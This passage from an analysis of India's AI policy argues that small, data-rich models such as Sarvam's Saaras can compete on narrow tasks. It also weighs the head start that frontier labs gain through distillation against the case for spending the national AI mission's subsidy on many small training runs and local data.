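The strategy looks sound for narrow tasks. Sarvam's speech model Saaras handles all 22 scheduled languages, telephone-quality audio and speech that mixes languages. A frontier company's extra billions don't automatically get it recordings of, for example, Maithili spoken over a bad phone line, so an Indian team with the right data can compete.

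India's rivals also make small models for general language work. In November, Sarvam compared its upgraded 105B model with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and reported similar results at a much lower price, according to Kanchwala in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. This is progress, but Flash-Lite benefits from what Google learned from its larger models. Developers commonly train small models on the answers of big ones, so the company with the best big model also has a head start on small ones. That head start is the strongest point in Dham's favour, and it explains how a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters could be so far ahead of Sarvam's on the independent index.

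Some tasks also seem to need large models. Sarvam wants a trillion-parameter model partly for cybersecurity, and the government fears losing access to foreign models for that work.

If Wadhwa's argument is right, it also weakens the case for giving a few companies most of the Mission's subsidy. The main reason for doing so is that large models need thousands of GPUs at once. If India chose to compete with small models instead, it could pay for a hundred training runs the size of Param-1 with Rs 110 crore, about a tenth of what the Mission has promised its model builders. It could spend much of the rest on recordings and documents that no foreign company has.
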